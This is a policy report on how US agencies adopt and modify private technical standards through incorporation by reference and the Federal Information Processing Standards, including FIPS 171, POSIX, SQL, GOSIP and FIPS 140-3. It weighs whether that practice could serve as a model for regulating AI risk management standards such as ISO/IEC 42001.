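# Incorporating AI risk management standards into regulation: how far the Federal Information Processing Standards offer a model

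## How governments use private technical standards

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to make, measure, test or manage something. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives examples in *Documentary Standards*, including the IEEE 802.11 specifications for wireless internet, methods for measuring a cancer patient's radiation dose, and procedures for managing food safety. NIST, a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce, publishes few such documents itself. Private organisations write most of them. In *Guidelines for NIST Staff Participating in Voluntary Standards Developing Organizations' Activities*, Johnsen and Pugh (2002) counted more than 400 of these organisations in the United States, of which 20 produced about 80% of the standards. They noted that government drives the development of standards in most other countries.

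American agencies nevertheless depend on these documents. An agency that needs a rule about wiring or batteries can write the technical content itself or cite a standard that industry engineers have already drafted and debated. Citing a standard is cheaper and gives the agency expertise it may lack. It also means that public rules are partly written by unelected people whose employers must follow them, so the US government attaches conditions to the practice.

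### What counts as a voluntary consensus standard

A voluntary consensus standard is a technical standard written by a private organization, called a standards body, under rules of openness, balance, due process, appeal and consensus. Nobody has to follow it until a law or contract requires it. The best-known standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva; the engineers' association IEEE and ASTM International in the United States; and CEN and CENELEC in Europe. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits US standards bodies and represents the United States at ISO, but does not write standards itself.

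The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending and regulation, sets out the five rules in Circular A-119, its standing instruction to agencies on standards. In the current text OMB (2016) describes them roughly as follows:

- openness: interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms, under transparent procedures;
- balance: a broad range of parties has a meaningful role, and no single interest dominates;
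- due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, leaves time to study drafts and has a fair way of resolving conflicting views;
- appeal: complaints about procedure get an impartial hearing;
- consensus: "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", after fair consideration of objections.

If the standard contains patented technology, the standards body also needs a policy under which patent owners license it to users of the standard, free or at a reasonable royalty.

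A committee can follow all of these rules and still publish a weak standard, so OMB tells agencies to judge separately how much protection a standard gives, whether its wording is clear and whether they could enforce it. OMB considers a standards body's procedures, not its location, so an ISO standard can qualify as readily as an ASTM one.

### From proposal to publication

ISO takes a standard through six stages. First, someone proposes a new standard, and the national standards bodies on the relevant technical committee vote on whether there is a worldwide need for it. At least five of them must also actively back the project and nominate experts. A working group of experts then writes a working draft, which may go through several versions. The experts serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. Next, the technical committee circulates a committee draft, and its national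 members comment and vote on it until they agree on the technical content.

ISO then sends the text as a draft International Standard to all its member bodies, which have three months to vote. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. If 30 countries participate in the committee and 60 vote in all, at least 20 of the 30 must vote yes, and 16 votes against from any of the 60 are enough to send the draft back. Members then have two months to vote yes or no on a final draft under the same rules, and ISO publishes the standard if it passes. Because a fairly small minority can block a text, committees have good reason to choose wording that few members will oppose.

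ISO and IEC have since brought their technical work under a single set of procedures for the first time, which allows appeals against decisions of subcommittees, technical committees and the management board above them (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO reviews each published standard at least every five years, and the responsible committee can start a review sooner. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that tracks AI standards, gives the same interval for standards bodies in general, which is longer than ChatGPT has been publicly available.

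### Incorporation by reference

A published standard is not binding on its own. A government can make it binding through incorporation by reference, which means giving an outside document the force of a rule by citing it rather than reprinting it. For example, the National Fire Protection Association, a private non-profit, publishes the National Electrical Code, which covers the safe installation of wiring. According to the online guide *U.S. Standards System*, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator of workplace safety, adopted the Code by citing it in its regulations. An employer whose wiring fell short of the Code could then be violating federal law. Agencies do this often enough that NIST maintains a public catalogue of the cited documents, the *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database*.

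Standards bodies revise their texts, so a regulator has to decide which edition counts. A fixed reference cites one dated edition, which still applies after later editions appear. An open reference cites the standard "as revised", so new editions take legal effect without a new rule. The Department of Agriculture's rules on organic food use fixed references, including one to ASTM D6400-12, a specification for compostable plastics that ASTM approved in May 2012. Rioux (2023), in *Twenty-Fifth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, found that the department was still using that edition in fiscal year 2021.

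A fixed reference lets the public know exactly what the law requires, but the law becomes outdated over time. An open reference stays current but lets a private committee change legal duties on its own. To keep fixed references from becoming outdated, OMB says agencies should re-examine each incorporated standard every three to five years, or earlier if safety or technology makes it urgent. It also says an agency that decides against the newest edition should explain why in its final rule.

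### The preference for private standards in US law

Federal agencies cannot choose freely between private standards and their own. Early versions of OMB Circular A-119 directed them to rely on voluntary standards where feasible. Congress wrote that policy into section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which became law in 1996. OMB then aligned the Circular's terms with the Act in *Circular No. A-119 Revised* (1998) and revised it again in 2016. Agencies still work under the Circular. The National Archives, for example, filed its *2025 National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act Report* (2026) under it in March 2026.

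Section 12(d) places three duties on agencies. They must use voluntary consensus standards in place of government-unique standards when they regulate and when they buy. They must consult the standards bodies and take part in their work, where this serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. They must also report when they use a government-unique standard instead. A government-unique standard is one that the federal government develops for its own use and that private companies generally follow only when a regulation, purchase or programme requires it.

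The preference does not apply where using a private standard would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical". OMB defines "impractical" broadly, to include standards that would fail to serve the agency's needs, that are infeasible, inadequate or inefficient, or that are more burdensome or less useful than an alternative. The agency makes this judgement itself and keeps its power to decide how much risk is acceptable. It can also adopt only part of a standard, which still counts as "using" it under OMB's definition.

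The Consumer Product Safety Commission incorporated UL 4200A, a private safety standard, into a recent rule on products containing button batteries, which young children can swallow. But Reese's Law, the statute behind the rule, also requires labelling on the packaging of the batteries themselves. The commission's staff examined fourteen voluntary and foreign standards and found none that met this requirement on its own, so the commission drew on several to write its own labelling requirement. *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) lists that requirement as one of only two new government-unique standards in fiscal year 2024. The report also lists the commission's older bunk-bed rules, because they go beyond an ASTM standard to protect children from entrapment.

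An agency that makes such an exception must explain it to NIST by 31 December each year, and NIST passes the explanations to OMB. Reczek counted 83 government-unique standards in use across the reporting agencies, compared with the 80 Rioux counted three years earlier. Both figures are undercounts, partly because they leave out the Department of Defense and NASA, which report by category. Agencies also need not list a government standard that has no private counterpart, so the figures measure exceptions to the preference rather than how much standard-writing the government does.

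The figures for private standards are much larger. According to NIST's *Federal Agencies Double Their Use of Private-Sector Standards*, 28 agencies used 5,453 voluntary consensus standards in new or revised regulations and specifications in fiscal year 2000, twice as many as the year before. The Department of Defense alone has now formally adopted 7,837 private standards. In fiscal year 2025 it cancelled 298 military documents but replaced only seven of them with private standards, so most of that year's reduction came from removing old documents.

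A World Trade Organization agreement also requires the United States to base its technical regulations for products on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement does not cover services, so it may not apply to AI that companies sell as an online service.

### Four strengths of reference

When a government cites a standard, the legal effect can range from slight to severe. The weakest form is guidance, in which the government recommends the standard but attaches no consequence to it. *U.S. Standards System* describes agencies that use standards as guidelines for meeting a general requirement, but may still find that a company that followed them broke the rule.

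A government can give a standard more force by making it a condition of purchase. It then buys only from suppliers that meet the standard, so the standard binds only those that want the contract. For a company with many government customers, such a condition may differ little from a legal duty.

Governments can reward companies for following a standard while leaving it optional, through a safe harbour or a presumption of conformity. A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows a named standard or framework. The European Union uses a presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company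 may comply another way, but must itself show that it has done so.

The strongest way for a government to use a private standard is to make it mandatory, as with the electrical code. A company then has no other way to comply unless the regulator provides one, and failing to meet the standard breaks the law.

When a contract, legal protection or penalty depends on a standard, someone has to determine whether a company has met it. This is called conformity assessment, and it includes testing, inspection, audit, certification and a supplier's own declaration. OMB does not prefer any one method and leaves the choice to the agency.

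### FIPS and the AI documents

The Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) are standards for government computer systems. NIST issues them after the Secretary of Commerce approves them. By statute, they bind federal agencies but not the public. Since the 1960s, NIST and its predecessor have used FIPS to adopt private standards, either whole or with changes.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary consensus standard for organisations that develop or use AI. As a management system standard, it covers how an organisation runs a process (its policies, roles, records and reviews), not how well a product must perform.

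NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary advice on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. NIST wrote it on instructions from Congress, after workshops and rounds of public comment.

Both AI documents are AI risk management standards in the broad sense, because they describe how an organisation should find, assess, treat and monitor the risks of its AI systems, but their status under the 1995 Act differs. The NIST framework is a government document. NIST consulted widely, but no standards body put the text to a vote, so it is not a voluntary consensus standard and the statutory preference does not cover it. It also fits poorly in the government-unique category, since NIST wrote it for any organisation to use. Its status could change if a standards body used it as the basis for a standard, as ISO and IEC did with NIST's Cybersecurity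 Framework.

FIPS are also hard to classify. The Department of Commerce reported no government-unique standards for fiscal year 2025, even though it includes NIST, which develops FIPS. The department gave no reason, but it may regard FIPS as based on private standards or as having no private alternative.

On formal grounds, ISO/IEC 42001 most clearly qualifies for the preference, because OMB's definition of a standard includes management systems practices. The definition excludes institutional codes of ethics, and so presumably many companies' published AI principles. But OMB also prefers standards that state required results, and it advises closer scrutiny of those based on factors less objective than measurement. A laboratory can test whether an encryption product carries out an algorithm correctly, but whether a company manages the risks of its AI well is much more a matter of judgement.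 Through FIPS, the US government has chosen private standards, altered them where necessary, given them legal force, tested products against them and revised them. How much of that practice could work for AI risk management standards, and where would governments need to do something different?

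## How FIPS adopts and changes industry standards

### Legal authority and reach

Two federal statutes divide the work of making a FIPS between NIST and the Secretary of Commerce. Section 278g-3 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Computer standards program*, makes NIST responsible for developing standards for federal information systems. NIST must let the public comment on its proposals and recommends to the Secretary how far each should be binding. Under section 11331 of title 40, the Secretary then has six months to decide. The Secretary can make a standard "compulsory and binding" where that would improve the efficiency or security of federal systems, and must do so for minimum security requirements. The President can overrule the Secretary but may not delegate that power.

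The procedure resembles the one for ordinary regulations. According to NIST's *Procedures for Developing FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards) Publications*, the agency announces its plan in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, and usually takes comments for 30 to 90 days. It then publishes a draft for another round of comments, sends the final text to the Secretary for approval and announces the approval. NIST proposed FIPS 200, on minimum security requirements, in July 2005, and the notice of approval appeared in the Federal Register (2006) the following March.

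People can comment on a proposed FIPS but, unlike ISO committee members, they cannot vote on it. In 1994 the government adopted FIPS 185, an encryption standard that let authorities recover the keys, despite an overwhelmingly negative response from industry and users, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). A FIPS is therefore not itself a voluntary consensus standard, although it can contain one.

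FIPS bind executive agencies and cover any system that a contractor or other organisation runs for an agency. State agencies that administer federal programmes such as Medicaid must also comply, according to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*. National security systems, including those for intelligence and weapons, have separate rules. Some FIPS are optional even for civilian agencies, and each standard has a section on when agencies must use it. An AI company that runs a system for a federal agency could therefore come under a FIPS, but its products for the general public would not.

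In the early 1990s, the head of an agency could waive a FIPS if complying with it would harm the agency's mission or cause a major financial loss that savings elsewhere in government would not offset. The agency head had to give reasons in writing, notify Congress and publish a notice. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) requires agencies to follow mandatory FIPS and has no waiver provision. NIST's *FIPS General Information* confirms that the waiver clauses still printed in some older FIPS no longer have effect.

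Agencies may still set stricter security rules, but the standard itself must now include any allowance for hard cases. That would matter for a binding AI standard, because agencies use AI for work as different as translating documents and screening benefit claims.

Congress also bars NIST from requiring specific products or technical solutions in these standards. NIST must allow alternatives that protect systems equally well and should set performance requirements where it can. In 2022 Congress required NIST to develop performance standards and guidelines for high-risk biometric identification systems, including facial recognition. The statute already covers this one use of AI, but it calls for a measure of how well systems work, which a management system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide.

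### Adopting a standard whole

The simplest FIPS are little more than cover sheets for industry standards. FIPS 2-1, *Perforated Tape Code for Information Interchange* (1985), is two pages long and was issued by the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988. Its abstract states that it "adopts in whole" an ANSI standard from 1965, so anyone who wanted to know how to punch characters into paper tape had to read the ANSI document.

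The tape standard depended on ASCII, the code that gives each letter, digit and punctuation mark a number so that computers can exchange text. The National Bureau of Standards' *Code for Information Interchange* (1968) had adopted ASCII at the start of the series. Its last edition, FIPS 1-2, combined three ANSI standards, which covered the code itself, symbols for its control characters and rules for extending it.

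FIPS 107 did the same for local computer networks. It adopted two IEEE standards, including 802.3, which describes the technology better known as Ethernet. The IEEE (1985) edition of 802.3 carries a notice of the federal adoption, so agencies and manufacturers could work from the same text. The government moved quickly, issuing FIPS 107 in October 1984, sixteen months after IEEE approved 802.3 and seven weeks before ANSI approved it.

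Adoption without changes suits standards that leave little room for choice. Computers need to use the same number for the letter A to exchange text correctly, so a federal version with a different number would have made agencies' systems incompatible with everyone else's.

### Narrowing the options

Other industry standards offer so many options that two products can both comply and still fail to work together. One example is ANSI X9.17, a 1985 banking standard for creating, sending, replacing and destroying encryption keys, the secret numbers that two parties need to read each other's encrypted messages. A system that supported every option would have been complex and expensive. NIST's *Key Management Using ANSI X9.17* (1992), or FIPS 171, therefore reviewed 27 of the options, fixing 17 for federal use and leaving ten open.

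| Option in ANSI X9.17 (numbered as in FIPS 171) | Federal choice |
|---|---|
| 3. Order of items in a request for keys | One set order |
| 4. Error-detection code in request and error messages | Mandatory |
| 6. Method of generating keys | Only methods that NIST approves |
| 7. Names for keys | Mandatory, even if the parties share only one key |
| 8. Characters in key and facility names | No asterisks, carriage returns or line feeds |
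| 9. Keys that encrypt other keys | Pairs mandatory, single keys forbidden |
| 10. Tying a key to the identities of its sender and receiver ("notarization") | Mandatory between two parties without a key centre |
| 13. Odd parity, a simple check for errors in a key | Mandatory |
| 15. Encryption of the starting values used with keys | Mandatory |
| 17. Messages that cancel keys | Equipment must be able to send and receive them |
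| 18. Naming the key that authenticates a cancellation | Mandatory |
| 19. General error code "C" | Mandatory where no specific code fits |
| 20. Response when message counters disagree | At least one attempt at automatic correction |
| 21. Line breaks between fields | Forbidden |
| 22. Logging of key-management messages | Mandatory for all of them |
| 26. Keys that a translation centre may handle | Only pairs of keys that encrypt other keys |
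| 27. Handling of messages that arrive out of order at or from a key centre | The method in the standard's Appendix F |

The ten open options mostly concerned how an agency organised its work, such as whether it generated its own keys or obtained them from a central office. NIST gave a short reason for each decision. For example, it banned line breaks between fields because ANSI's 1986 revision of a related standard had made messages with line breaks incompatible with messages without them.

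NIST also had to settle what some passages meant. Engineers building systems to X9.17 had found ambiguities and contradictions in it, and an appendix to FIPS 171 deals with 19 of them. One passage prohibited an error message in reply to a faulty acknowledgement, while another implied that the system had to send one. NIST chose the prohibition. Vague wording in a management standard may go unnoticed for longer because engineers don't have to turn the text into working equipment.

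POSIX, an international standard for how programs request operating system services such as opening files, needed similar treatment. NIST's *Portable Operating System Interface (POSIX)* (1993), or FIPS 151-2, adopted it with 16 modifications. Most of these made an optional feature mandatory or set a minimum value. For instance, a system had to let a user belong to at least eight groups and run at least 25 processes at once. A program that relied on these features would then run on any system that met the federal standard. A system that conformed to FIPS 151-2 also conformed to the original standard, as NIST (1995) pointed out in its testing policy, so vendors did not need to build a separate version for the government.

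NIST intervened more heavily in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *Database Language SQL* (1993), or FIPS 127-2, adopted the ANSI standard with six exceptions. ANSI had defined three levels of conformance, and NIST required only the lowest. NIST also created its own level, Transitional SQL, about halfway between ANSI's lowest and middle levels, which agencies could request when they bought a database. Other changes removed support for a programming language that was not a FIPS and required even the most basic products to flag non-standard code. NIST also set default sizes, such as 18 bytes for a name, and Oracle kept listing them in its documentation after the standard lapsed.

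The extra level, Transitional SQL, contained an inconsistency. A change notice issued under the old letterhead of the National Bureau of Standards describes the problem, and the ANSI committee responsible for SQL recommended a fix. A government has little to maintain when it only chooses among a standard's options, but it has to find and correct its own mistakes once it writes new technical content.

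That distinction matters for ISO/IEC 42001, which lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk and decide which controls to apply, as long as it gives reasons. NIST could narrow this freedom for federal agencies, for example by making certain controls mandatory. But X9.17 spelled out most of its alternatives, so NIST could often pick from a list. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such list for acceptable risk, so NIST would have to write the criteria itself, which would be closer to inventing Transitional SQL than to choosing options in X9.17.

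### Adding restrictions

A government can also adopt an outside method and add its own limits. NIST does this in FIPS 186-5, the current standard for digital signatures, which let anyone check who signed an electronic document and whether it has changed since.

The original FIPS 186 of 1994 specified the government's own algorithm, DSA, although the National Research Council noted that industry appeared to be settling on a rival, RSA. Later editions added RSA and another family of signatures from ANSI banking standards. Since FIPS 186-5 came out in February 2023, agencies may use DSA only to check old signatures, so the outside methods have replaced it for new ones.

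For RSA, FIPS 186-5 relies on a specification that the company RSA Laboratories wrote. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, reissued it as RFC 8017. An RSA signer publishes two numbers, a modulus *n* and an exponent *e*, and keeps a third number, *d*, secret. To sign a document, the signer's software converts it into a number *m* and computes

*s* = *m*^*d* mod *n*,

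where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone can then compute *s*^*e* mod *n* and check that the result is *m*.

The security of the signature depends on the size of *n*, because an attacker who can split *n* into its prime factors can work out *d*. RFC 8017 sets no minimum size for *n* and allows *e* to be as small as 3. NIST requires *n* to be at least 2,048 bits long and *e* to be greater than 2^16 (65,536) and less than 2^256. It also limits which hash functions the signer may use to condense a document into a short number. A signature within these limits is still an ordinary RSA signature, so standard software can check it.

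NIST adopted the specification's method but decided for itself how much security federal systems required. A regulator could do the same for AI where a risk has an agreed measure, such as the error rate of a face recognition system under stated conditions. It could use a privately developed test method and set its own maximum. It would be much harder to set a numerical threshold for whether a company has properly considered its system's effects on society.

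### When industry adopts a federal standard

Federal standards also influence industry standards. In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards asked the public for an encryption algorithm, IBM submitted one, and the bureau published a version of it in 1977 as FIPS 46, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). ANSI adopted the algorithm in 1981, and the banking industry based X9.17 on it. When NIST adopted X9.17 in FIPS 171, it adopted rules that private committees had written for using a federal algorithm.

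The changes to POSIX also outlasted the federal standard. NIST withdrew FIPS 151-2 in 2000, but The Open Group, an industry consortium, explains that the IEEE standard of 2001 incorporated restrictions from it, including the minimum of eight groups. Government changes can thus serve as a trial, and the standards body can later adopt those that prove useful.

No law makes private companies follow FIPS, but the National Research Council said they matter outside government, partly because many companies take a FIPS as an official endorsement of good practice and federal purchasing gives suppliers a reason to comply. The council also warned that a formal standard can freeze a technology too early or favour particular companies. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) illustrates the risk of freezing a technology. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that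 found a DES key in less than three days, but NIST did not withdraw the standard until May 2005.

NIST now treats influencing industry standards as part of its work, and may ask standards bodies to adopt the technical content of a FIPS as an international standard. It could do the same with its AI Risk Management Framework, although the framework is not a FIPS.

### GOSIP: a mandate that failed

Agencies may not use a standard even when it is legally binding. In 1988 the government issued FIPS 146, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP). As with the POSIX and SQL standards, the government selected options from outside standards. It took these from Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of international standards meant to let computers from any manufacturer communicate. From August 1990, agencies buying new networking products had to specify GOSIP wherever it covered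 the functions they needed. The first version covered email and file transfer.

Agencies already had an alternative in TCP/IP, the internet's protocols, which the Department of Defense had paid to develop. TCP/IP came with many computers at no extra cost and connected its users to a fast-growing network. OSI products were late, expensive and scarce, and few other organisations used them. The mandate covered only what agencies bought, so an agency could buy OSI software, leave it switched off and keep using TCP/IP. Agencies could also seek waivers.

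NIST convened a panel to review the policy, and in 1994 the panel recommended giving agencies more choice. FIPS 146-2, issued in May 1995, removed the requirement to specify GOSIP and let agencies choose other open standards, including those of the internet. It also had a new title, *Profiles for Open Systems Internetworking Technologies*. The government withdrew it in November 1998.

OSI had strong formal support. National bodies had voted for its standards at ISO, and several governments backed them. But a networking standard is of little use to an agency if the people it needs to reach use something else. An AI management standard depends less on wide adoption, since an agency can manage its own risks whether or not others follow the same standard.

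The gap between what an agency buys and how it uses it is a more serious concern for AI. An agency could satisfy a purchasing rule by choosing a supplier certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and still use the supplier's system carelessly. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover the agency's own conduct as well as its contracts.

### How often FIPS changed the standards they adopted

People often describe FIPS as modified versions of industry standards, and many did come from industry. NIST's *Withdrawn FIPS Listed by Number*, last updated in December 2008, covers 188 FIPS numbers. For 86 of them, or 46%, the title line cites a numbered outside standard, usually from ANSI. Five more refer less precisely to an outside standard or specification, which raises the share to 48%. Much of the rest is material the government produced for its own use, such as codes for states and counties and guidelines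 on passwords.

These figures probably understate how much FIPS borrowed from industry. When NIST withdrew 33 FIPS at once, it explained in *Announcing Approval of Withdrawal of Thirty-Three Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) Publications* (2000) that most of them adopted voluntary industry standards. Yet only 15 of the 33 have a numbered outside standard in the title line.

There is much less evidence that the government modified the standards it adopted, because titles rarely show whether the text was changed. Of the 86, FIPS 171, 127-2 and 151-2 clearly change the industry standard, while FIPS 2-1 states that it makes no changes. Two more, for graphics files and engineering drawings, list a military specification alongside the industry standard in their title lines, which suggests that NIST added requirements. There may well be other cases, but the list alone cannot show that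 modification was common. Even in the three clear cases, NIST mainly chose among options, made optional features mandatory or set minimum values, and it seldom contradicted the original.

NIST also uses FIPS more sparingly now. It develops one when a statute requires it, or when the government has a compelling cybersecurity need and no acceptable voluntary consensus standard exists. This policy is narrower than section 11331, which also allows binding standards to make federal systems more efficient. If NIST considered ISO/IEC 42001 good enough, agencies could cite it directly under the 1995 Act, and NIST would have little reason to issue a FIPS. A FIPS on AI would make more sense if NIST found the international standard useful but in need of changes. NIST recently took this approach in FIPS 140-3, its standard for encryption products, which adopts an international standard but replaces its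 annexes.

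## FIPS 140-3: an international standard with its annexes replaced

### Modules, levels and requirement areas

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, signs it or manages the keys. It can be a chip, a circuit board, software or a combination of these, and its maker must define a boundary around everything that belongs to it. On 30 November 2026, NIST's list of modules awaiting approval included Samsung solid-state drives, Cisco routers, Apple's encryption software and a Pitney Bowes device for securing postage.

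NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, requires federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information to use modules that meet the standard or that the government has approved for classified work.

The standard has four security levels because a module in a guarded server room faces fewer threats than one in a device that anyone can pick up. Level 1 sets basic requirements that an ordinary software library can meet. At Level 2, tampering with hardware must leave signs, such as a broken seal, and the module must check that an operator has the right role. At Level 3, the module must identify the individual operator, and hardware must erase its unprotected keys if someone opens a removable cover. Level 4 requires protection around the whole module and against abnormal temperatures and voltages, and operators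 must prove their identity in more than one way.

Within each level, the requirements fall into eleven areas:

| Area | What the requirements cover |
|---|---|
| Module specification | What the module consists of, where its boundary lies and which services use approved cryptography |
| Interfaces | How data, commands and status information enter and leave |
| Roles, services and authentication | Who may use which functions, and how the module checks |
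| Software and firmware security | Protecting the module's code from unauthorised changes |
| Operational environment | The operating system on which the module runs |
| Physical security | Seals, enclosures and responses to tampering |
| Non-invasive security | Attacks from outside the module, such as measuring its power consumption to work out a key |
| Sensitive security parameter management | Creating, entering, storing and erasing keys and similar data |
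| Self-tests | Checks that the module runs on itself before and during use |
| Life-cycle assurance | Design, development, the vendor's own testing, delivery and end of life |
| Mitigation of other attacks | Defences against attacks that the other areas leave out |

Laboratories rate each area separately. Apple, for example, has submitted a hardware key store at Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. A buyer worried about theft can look for a high physical security rating without paying for the highest level in every other area.

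Ten of the eleven areas mainly concern the product. The eleventh, life-cycle assurance, also covers how the vendor works, so it is the closest to a management system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. But the laboratory looks only at how the vendor developed and delivered one module, not how it runs the company.

### From a federal standard to an international one and back

A working group from government and industry wrote the first version, FIPS 140-1, which appeared in 1994 and already had four levels and eleven areas. FIPS 140-2 replaced it in 2001. An international committee based ISO/IEC 19790 on the American text, and based a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, on NIST's instructions to its testing laboratories.

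FIPS 140-3 takes its security requirements from ISO/IEC 19790, *Information technology — Security techniques — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012). It takes its test methods from ISO/IEC 24759, *Information technology — Security techniques — Test requirements for cryptographic modules* (2017). FIPS 140-2 contained its own requirements, but the technical part of FIPS 140-3 is only three pages long and mostly lists the ISO/IEC documents and NIST's changes to them.

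The switch took a long time. NIST reviewed FIPS 140-2 after five years, but there was no consensus on how to proceed until ISO/IEC revised its standard in 2012. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Development*, in August 2015 the agency asked the public about using the ISO/IEC text, and the Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019. NIST scheduled the first tests for September 2020, nineteen years after FIPS 140-2 came out.

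The requirements changed little in that time, and the only major addition was the area on non-invasive attacks. *FIPS 140-3 Adopts ISO/IEC Standards* (Schaffer, 2019) describes the use of the ISO/IEC standards as the most notable change. NIST controlled the wording of FIPS 140-2, but it now relies on a text controlled by an international committee in which the United States is one of many members.

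In its Federal Register notice, NIST gave two reasons for accepting this. The 1995 Act directs agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards, and companies now build and sell commercial cryptography worldwide. A separate American standard would have required separate testing of many of the same products. Nine of those who responded to NIST in 2015 said customers had already asked them about testing to the ISO/IEC standards.

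NIST was also already familiar with the international standard, because the text was derived from NIST's own standard and its staff had taken part in the ISO/IEC work. That makes FIPS 140-3 a somewhat favourable precedent. ISO/IEC 42001 is not based on an earlier federal standard, so an agency that adopted it would have less experience of how its requirements work in practice.

### How the ISO/IEC texts allow changes

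With X9.17 and POSIX, NIST imposed its own choices on a finished standard. ISO/IEC 19790, by contrast, was written to let governments change it. Its six annexes contain binding requirements on matters such as documentation and permitted algorithms. An "approval authority", meaning any national or international organisation with a mandate to approve or evaluate security functions, may modify or replace them. atsec (2019), a company that tests modules, describes the annexes as a way for each authority to tailor the standard to its own needs.

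ISO/IEC 24759 has a similar provision for tests. It breaks ISO/IEC 19790 into short statements called assertions, each of which must be true for a module to pass. Under each assertion, it lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take. Each item has a code. TE02.20.03, for example, is the third test step under the twentieth assertion on module specification. Clause 5.2 allows a "validation authority" to modify, add or delete vendor evidence and test steps.

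This permission does not cover the assertions, which are quoted directly from ISO/IEC 19790. A government can therefore change how laboratories check most requirements, but not the requirements themselves. However, an authority could leave a requirement with little practical effect by deleting every test for it. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Test requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) keeps the permission and gives it to a "certification body".

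NIST makes its changes in a series of seven documents, SP 800-140 and SP 800-140A to F. They correspond to the ISO/IEC texts as follows, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, with the dates of two revisions taken from the revised documents and NIST's change log:

| NIST document | Subject | ISO/IEC 19790 | ISO/IEC 24759 | NIST's change | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-140 | Test requirements | – | 6.1 to 6.12 | Modifies | March 2020 |
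| SP 800-140A | Vendor's documentation | Annex A | 6.13 | Modifies | March 2020 |
| SP 800-140B | Security policy, a public description of the module | Annex B | 6.14 | Modifies | November 2023 |
| SP 800-140C | Approved security functions | Annex C | 6.15 | Replaces | July 2023 |
| SP 800-140D | Approved ways of generating and establishing keys and similar data | Annex D | 6.16 | Replaces | 2023 |
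| SP 800-140E | Approved ways of authenticating operators | Annex E | 6.17 | Replaces | March 2020 |
| SP 800-140F | Approved measures for testing defences against non-invasive attacks | Annex F | 6.18 | Replaces | March 2020 |

NIST replaces four of the six annexes and modifies the other two. In the Federal Register notice, NIST explained that it could substitute its own guidance for most of the supporting requirements, and that it was already using most of that guidance with FIPS 140-2. NIST could therefore leave the general requirements to the international standard while keeping control of the parts it cared about most.

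The arrangement also lets NIST act faster. The Secretary of Commerce must approve a FIPS, but NIST can issue its Special Publications (SPs) itself. FIPS 140-3 refers to the SP 800-140 series without dates, and the latest edition of each applies. These references are open and appear in a binding federal standard, but the government controls the documents they refer to. NIST can therefore change the list of permitted algorithms without asking the Secretary to approve a new standard or waiting for ISO/IEC to revise its own.

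Europe adopted the same text without using this option. In March 2020 the European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), the European edition of ISO/IEC 19790, without modification. CEN's rules require standards bodies in 34 countries to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

ISO/IEC 42001 also has annexes, one of which lists controls for managing AI, but no clause lets a public authority substitute its own list. To get an arrangement like the one for cryptography, a government would need to persuade ISO and IEC to add a role for public authorities in a later edition. Governments could then set different requirements without each writing its own version of the whole standard.

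### One requirement from the ISO/IEC text to the certificate

The rule on approved security functions shows how these documents work together. A security function is a cryptographic method such as encryption, digital signing or hashing. Suppose a company makes an encrypted disk drive and wants to sell it to federal agencies.

The first layer is the main text of ISO/IEC 19790. It requires a module to provide at least one cryptographic service that uses an approved algorithm, function or process. The module must also have an "approved mode of operation", a set of services that includes at least one such service. These provisions apply at all four levels but do not name the approved methods.

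Annex C of the ISO/IEC standard lists approved security functions in eight categories, including block ciphers, stream ciphers, hash functions and random bit generation. A company selling only to buyers who use the international text could work from this annex.

For the federal market, the company must use SP 800-140C instead of Annex C. *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)-Approved Security Functions* (Calis, 2023) replaces the ISO/IEC list completely and rules out every function that NIST has not approved. Since July 2023, the document has referred readers to a web page instead of containing the list itself, so that NIST can update the list without reissuing the publication.

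That page, NIST's *SP 800-140C*, permits the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the company would probably use for its drive. Unlike Annex C, it has no heading for stream ciphers, so a product built around a stream cipher could qualify under the ISO/IEC list but fail under NIST's. It also limits some older methods. Since January 2024, modules may use Triple-DES, a strengthened form of the Data Encryption Standard, only to process data already protected with it. SKIPJACK, the algorithm from the unpopular key-recovery standard FIPS 185, may be used only for decryption.

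NIST has changed the list several times since moving it online. In August 2024 it added two signature standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It added a family of methods for small devices in September 2025 and new rules for random number generators in June 2026. Changes this frequent would have been difficult to make through ISO/IEC, which normally reviews a standard only every five years.

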